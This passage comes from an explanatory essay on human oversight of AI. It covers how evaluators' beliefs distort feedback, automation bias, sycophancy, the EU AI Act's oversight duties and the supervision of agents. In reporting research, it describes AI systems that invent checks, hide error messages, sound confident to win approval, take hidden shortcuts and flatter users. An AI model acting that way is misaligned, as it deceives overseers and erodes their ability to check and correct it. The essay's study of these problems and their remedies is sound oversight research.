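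If the system invented the check, a method that ignores her beliefs will assign her rating of 1 to inventing checks and so treat inventing them as mildly good. Developers who know what she believed can do better, but her rating still gives them only one equation for two unknown weights. Weights of 4 for a real check and −6 for an invented one fit her rating, but so does a weight of 1 for each, which would mean she likes an invented check as much as a real one.

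Now suppose that she rates a second report with a recording attached, which convinces her that the system really checked the figures. She gives it 4, so the weight for real checking must be 4. The weight for an invented check is then:

(1 − 0.7 × 4) ÷ 0.3 = −6

The developers have learned how much she dislikes invented checks, though she has never caught one. They can now give the invented check its true value of −6, even when the report looks fine to her.

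Lang and Forré call what the evaluator's feedback leaves undetermined "ambiguity". There is ambiguity whenever some change in the weights would leave all her feedback the same but alter the true value of a behaviour the system could produce. If no such change exists, they call the belief model complete. The evaluator doesn't have to be right every time for the model to be complete, but her beliefs have to vary enough from one case to the next.

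If the manager never suspects that a check could be invented, she will give every such report a 4. The weight for invented checks then never affects her ratings, so it couldn't be inferred from even a thousand more of them. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in some code, so her feedback is consistent even with her liking such flaws. Adding another piece of code, in which she does notice a flaw, removes the ambiguity.

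Knowing something about a person's values in advance can also help. In another example, developers need a child's ratings of four suitably chosen stories to learn how much weight she gives to each of four story features. If they already know that her weight for scary stories is the exact opposite of her weight for moral lessons, they need only three ratings.

The calculation depends heavily on what the developers assume the manager believed. She was 70 per cent sure the system had checked the figures, which gives a weight of −6 for invented checks. If the developers assume she was 90 per cent sure, they will calculate −26, and if they assume 50 per cent, they will calculate −2. Real evaluators can't list all the features they care about, let alone say how strongly they believe each is present.

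Lang and Forré therefore show that the developers can use a different belief model, provided it is complete and can express every combination of values and feedback that the true one can. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a capable AI model. To imitate the evaluator's blind spots, developers might instruct that model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this part of the proposal speculative and have not tested it. The earlier version may well miss different things than a person does, and the developers would then correct for mistakes the evaluator never made.

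## How do overseers' beliefs about the AI and about themselves affect their checking?

An overseer is a person whose job is to check an AI system's outputs or actions and who can correct or stop them. The manager acts as one when she reads her system's draft reports before they go to clients. Whenever she disagrees with a draft, she has to decide whether to trust the system or herself. Her decision depends on her theories of the system and of herself, either of which may be wrong.

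### How the two beliefs combine

Suppose each question the manager checks has two possible answers, such as whether a contract allows a late delivery. She gets 60 per cent of these questions right but believes she gets 80 per cent right. The system gets 75 per cent right, but she believes it gets 70. Their mistakes are unrelated, as in the earlier example with her deputy. She expects:

she is right and the system is wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

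the system is right and she is wrong: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

She therefore expects to be right in 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63 per cent, of their disagreements. The true figures are:

she is right and the system is wrong: 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15

the system is right and she is wrong: 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30

When she and the system disagree, she is actually right 33 per cent of the time (0.15 ÷ 0.45). If she overrules it every time they disagree, 60 per cent of the final answers will be right, compared with 75 per cent if she accepts every draft unread.

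Correcting either belief brings her expectation closer to the truth:

| What she learns | Her accuracy, as she sees it | The system's accuracy, as she sees it | How often she expects to be right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 70% | 63% |
| The system's true accuracy | 80% | 75% | 57% |
| Her own true accuracy | 60% | 70% | 39% |
| Both | 60% | 75% | 33% |

In this example, learning her own true accuracy would change what she does, but learning only the system's would not, because she would still think herself the better judge. If she had put her own accuracy at 72 per cent, learning the system's true accuracy would have been enough to change what she does.

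Overseers who make the opposite errors, underrating themselves and overrating the AI, defer too much. For example, a deputy might be right 80 per cent of the time but think he is right 60 per cent of the time, while his system is right 70 per cent of the time but he thinks it is right 75 per cent of the time. He would expect to be right in only 33 per cent of their disagreements, when he is actually right in 63 per cent. If he always gave way, his accuracy would drop from 80 to 70 per cent. His deference would look like automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output with too little regard for evidence against it, even if he had considered all the evidence and reasoned correctly from his two false beliefs.

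An overseer who always defers adds nothing, so the manager is useful only if she can tell which questions she is good at. Suppose that she knows the answer to one question in five and guesses the rest, which also gives her an accuracy of 60 per cent. If she answers the questions she knows and accepts the system's answers to the others, she will get:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.80

That is better than either could do alone. But if a new version of the system is right 95 per cent of the time, the same policy raises accuracy only to 96 per cent. It also means she never catches a mistake on a question she can't answer herself.

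These calculations assume that she reaches her answer independently. If she does, and she and the system agree, they will be right 82 per cent of the time (0.45 ÷ 0.55). If she reads the draft first and lets it persuade her, treating her agreement as a second opinion would count the system's answer twice, and the chance that the answer is right would stay at 75 per cent.

### Checking an answer one already believes

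Research on scalable oversight looks for ways people can judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. In an encouraging early result, Samuel Bowman and his colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the chatbot alone or people without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed those conversations. On a test of factual knowledge, people wrote an average of 4.5 messages to the chatbot when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they wrote none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred on the rest, like the manager in the example above. These results make it less likely that people succeeded by cross-examining the chatbot, but they don't show that talking to it did any harm, because harder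 questions probably prompted more messages too.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and estimated the probabilities again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and estimated them once more. Half of the participants also received six research suggestions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer.

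GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants' final answers were right 73 per cent of the time with the suggestions and 74 per cent without them, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. After their research, they were more confident in both its right and its wrong answers, though their confidence rose less for the wrong ones.

A rise in confidence can be reasonable even when the answer is wrong. Suppose that research turns up a contradiction for 40 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. If a participant finds no contradiction, the likelihood ratio in favour of GPT-4's answer is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, and her confidence should rise from 75 to about 83 per cent. But when she does find one, it should fall to about 27 per cent. Averaged over all the wrong answers, her confidence should therefore be:

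0.4 × 0.27 + 0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.61

People's average confidence in wrong answers rose in the experiment, whereas good research should lower it. Participants' accounts suggest this was because many took the absence of a contradiction as strong support, even on subjects where they would hardly have recognised one. One wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". The suggestions didn't help much with this. Experts who reviewed those for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39 per cent were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

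Recchia and colleagues plausibly attribute the rise to belief-consistent processing. But every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so we can't tell what people would have concluded without it. The pages they found may also have been misleading, especially if GPT-4 had learned its mistakes from similar pages.

The study tested simple methods with lay judges on questions with two answers, and its authors say the results reveal little about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and people who deferred to a newer model would probably score higher.

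### Advice that fits a stereotype

People sometimes trust an algorithm less than a person, and sometimes more. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make mistakes. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and her colleagues found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

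An overseer may also trust the same system more in some cases than in others. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments on advice in public administration. In the first, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. This doesn't rule out automation bias in the broad sense, because people may defer too readily to both algorithms and experts.

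The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. An overseer who does this can truthfully say she only followed the system's advice. Her approvals will look fair unless someone compares the cases in which she followed the advice with those in which she didn't.

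The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. Officials may also differ from other citizens in training or caution, or the earlier result may have been a fluke. Researchers have therefore tested the link between stereotypes and reliance on AI directly, but the results are mixed.

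### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. We would expect this if people often overruled an AI that was better at the task than they were.

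Most of that research involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons where researchers also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone.

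AI agents found the studies and extracted the figures, and the authors checked only small samples by hand. Results varied enormously between experiments. Part of the shortfall may come from comparing against the higher of two uncertain averages, which is likely to be inflated by chance. Most importantly for overseers, the averaged results don't measure what anyone believed, so an overseer's loss of accuracy could come from trusting herself too much, deferring on the wrong questions or being tired.

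### Illusions of competence

The manager in the first example went wrong mainly because she overrated herself. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI. For each of a series of logic questions, 249 participants chose an answer, saw an AI system's advice, and could then change their answer. The system was right two thirds of the time. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right.

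| Participants' view of their own score | Final accuracy | How often they switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% |

He and colleagues conclude that an illusion of competence leads people to rely too little on AI. The way the groups are defined makes this hard to establish. Two people might each guess that they got four questions right. One follows the AI's advice and gets five, so she has underestimated herself. The other ignores it and gets two, so he has overestimated himself. They have the same opinion of themselves, and he counts as an overestimator because he relied less on the AI. Luck will also have sorted people into groups, as it did in the simulation of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

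When the AI was wrong, people who overestimated themselves stood by their own right answers less than people who underestimated themselves, scoring 0.27 compared with 0.67 on the researchers' measure. This also fits badly with simple overconfidence, which should have made them stand by those answers. However, the AI was wrong so seldom that each person had few chances to do this.

Better evidence comes from measuring confidence before people see the advice. In 2022 Leah Chong and her colleagues had people solve chess puzzles with an AI adviser. Whether people accepted its suggestions depended more on their confidence in themselves than on their confidence in the AI. This supports the first half of the argument, that people's beliefs about themselves affect how much they rely on an AI, but it doesn't show how often their confidence is mistaken.

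Working with AI may distort people's view of their own ability. In a 2026 study, Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and their colleagues had people solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. People at every level of ability overestimated themselves, so the least able no longer stood out for doing so. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. If the manager edits good drafts all year, she may come to credit herself with some of their quality, and so trust her own judgement more when she disagrees with one.

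### Flattery and influence that people don't notice

Chatbots often agree with their users and praise them, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2025 Steve Rathje and his colleagues reported experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political subjects with chatbots. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their opinions, and rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence. Participants also tended to see the flattering chatbot as unbiased and a disagreeing one as biased, as naive realism predicts.

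The same year, Myra Cheng and her colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were in the right and less willing to make amends, but rated its answers more highly.

None of these participants was checking the AI's work, so we can only infer that flattery makes overseers worse at checking. The inference is fairly strong, because flattery affects both beliefs in the first example. A manager whose system praises her corrections may think more highly of both her own judgement and the system. Whether she then overrules it too often or too rarely depends on which opinion rises more.

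People can also absorb a system's errors without noticing. In 2024 Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot had people look briefly at sets of 12 faces and say whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. The participants called 53 per cent of the sets sad, a slight bias. A neural network trained on their answers called 65 per cent sad. New participants who saw the network's answers went from calling about 50 per cent sad to about 56 per cent. People who exchanged answers with other people showed no such drift.

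In another of their experiments, participants judged the movement of dots and saw the answers of different algorithms. They thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, though both had changed their judgements by about the same amount. An AI's bias can therefore become part of the standard an overseer uses to check it. If her system slightly overstates risks, a report that states them correctly may come to look careless to her.

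### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

The bias blind spot suggests that an overseer will find faults in a system more easily than in herself. Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge tested this in 2024. Participants made a series of judgements, such as rating rental listings, that an irrelevant feature like the host's race could influence. They then assessed how biased the decisions were. Some believed the decisions were their own, and others believed they came from an algorithm that had learned from their decisions.

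People saw more bias in an algorithm's decisions than in their own, even when the decisions were identical and they could earn money by answering honestly. At least one of the two assessments must therefore have been wrong. The difference was greatest among people with the largest bias blind spots. Participants saw about as much bias in the algorithm as in other people, and they were more willing to correct decisions when they thought an algorithm had made them.

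The manager could use this to check whether she treats one supplier's mistakes more harshly than another's, by reviewing her past decisions presented as an algorithm's output. But it could also mislead her. If a system has learned from her ratings, she may condemn its bias and correct its output without suspecting that the bias came from her.

### Links that are still inferences

Other findings from social psychology, such as correspondence bias, probably apply to overseers too, but the main evidence for them comes from judgements about people. When a system produces a poor report because the request was vague, the manager may conclude that the system is poor, just as readers took an assigned essay to be the writer's opinion. She can test this more easily than she could with an employee, by rewording the request and running it again.

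Belief perseverance can also affect checking. Suppose a developer announces a high test score, then withdraws it because the test questions had been in the model's training data. A manager who noticed a dozen good answers in the meantime may keep most of her confidence in the model, even though she noticed them only because she expected good answers.

Researchers have tested how leading questions affect answers, but how often overseers ask them while checking is unknown. Interviewees usually went along with a leading question, and in 2023 Mrinank Sharma and his colleagues at Anthropic found that AI assistants often gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it. An overseer who asks "Isn't this figure too high?" may therefore be told that it is, whether or not it is.

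An employee seldom changes overnight, but a developer can replace an AI model while its name and manner stay the same. Evidence from before the replacement should then count for much less, and an overseer whose theory of the old model was accurate could trust the new one too much or too little.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or criminal proceedings. Under Article 14, providers must design each system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match made by certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it.

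These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, though overseers are likely to have others. The Act requires the provider to make awareness of the bias possible. Laux and Ruschemeier think this duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones, because the bias arises in the deployer's office, where workload and training affect it. The deployer's duty is to choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence. A violation would also be hard to prove,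 because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have concluded.

Even if the law makes overseers aware of automation bias, that awareness may do little. When Pronin and colleagues told students that most people rate themselves too highly, most of the students still defended their own ratings. An overseer who learns about automation bias could likewise think it affects her colleagues but not her. The requirement for two separate confirmations doesn't depend on anyone recognising their own bias, although two people who share the same theory of the system may still make the same mistake.

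Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which the overseer is responsible for preventing harm but has no real means of doing so. A small study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, illustrates how this might happen. In four workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

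### Overseeing agents

An AI agent plans how to reach a goal and carries out the plan using other software, for example by editing files or sending messages. If the manager asks an agent to update her client records, it may take dozens of steps before reporting that it has finished. She then needs a theory of how the agent works as well as an opinion of its results.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed a task, and only a closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh argue that an overseer can step in effectively only if she knows the agent's limits, can see what it does and has real control over it.

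They also argue that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. This can happen even if the overseer's theory of the agent is correct. Suppose an overseer knows that one in 500 of an agent's requests for approval would do harm. A request arrives with a warning sign that is 20 times more likely to appear in a harmful request than in a harmless one. The odds that the request is harmful rise from 1:499 to 20:499, a probability of about 4 per cent. She is right to think the request is probably fine, but checking it can still save time. If a harmful action would take 1,000 minutes to repair, approving the request unchecked would lead to about 40 minutes of repairs on average, while a check might take ten.

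People overlook things they rarely encounter. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for objects such as tools. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. This suggests, but doesn't show, that people overseeing AI agents would also miss rare harmful requests, since approving a long series of harmless ones is a similar task.

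Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the abilities an overseer needs. Users who face constant requests for approval stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at judging it. Some experienced programmers already assume that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

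Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use approvals to train the next version of the agent. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, the agent can learn to sound confident, much as the assistant in the earlier example learned to hide error messages. Their position paper draws on other people's research and partly on users' own reports. The evidence that people check less carefully over time is stronger than the evidence for the complete cycle.

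### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Overseers can keep their judgement independent of the AI's by recording their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, including having them decide first. Together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply explaining the advice did, but people liked the most effective ones least.

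Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and his colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The practice therefore helps most when the overseer judges the question better than the system does. Participants in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues all gave a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, but this was not enough to protect them. A layperson has little knowledge on which to base a first opinion about surgery.

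Giving people arguments for both sides is a version of considering the opposite, which reduced bias in students judging research on the death penalty. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions to answer with the help of GPT-3.5, which was right 75 per cent of the time by itself. People who only talked to it were right 69 per cent of the time. Those who also read its arguments for each answer reached 73 per cent, which was not reliably different from the model's own score. An earlier version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which matter most to an overseer.

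Debate between two AI advisers has done better in some tests. In 2023 Julian Michael and his colleagues found that human judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser. But the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50 per cent. A real system usually argues for the answer it would give anyway, which is mostly right. Recchia and colleagues know of no public test in which human judges using such a method did better than judges using a leading model that chose its own side.

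Feedback on the overseer's own accuracy addresses the false belief that did the most damage in the first example. He and colleagues gave some participants four practice questions with correct answers and explanations. Among those who had misjudged their scores, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.7 to 1.1 questions out of six. But the accuracy of those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73 to 55 per cent. He and colleagues suspect that the feedback made them feel superior to the AI.

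Regression to the mean could explain much of this, since luck in the first round helped sort people into the two groups. In the second round the groups scored almost the same, 55 and 51 per cent. The researchers found no significant difference in final performance between all those who had received feedback and those who hadn't. In 2024 Shuai Ma and colleagues had somewhat better results. After they helped people match their confidence to their accuracy, those people relied on AI more sensibly in some respects and made better decisions with it. Feedback is probably worth giving, but it should cover enough questions to separate ability from luck and report the AI's accuracy on the same questions.

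Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and seeded errors, which are mistakes planted in the AI's output to see whether the overseer catches them. They tested none of these measures, and the best evidence comes from neighbouring fields. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets afterwards, when targets were rare. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained engineering students to use an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail.

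Planted errors also help the manager estimate how many mistakes she misses. If she finds mistakes in 7 of 100 drafts, she can't tell from that alone whether the other 93 are sound. Suppose her deputy plants 20 mistakes and she catches 14. If real mistakes are as easy to catch as planted ones, she finds about 70 per cent of them, so there were probably about ten real mistakes and three reached a client. The 70 per cent figure is rough, because 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. It will also be too high if the deputy plants mistakes a person would make, such as a misspelt name, when the system's own mistakes are harder to spot, such as a fluent paragraph about a contract clause that doesn't exist.
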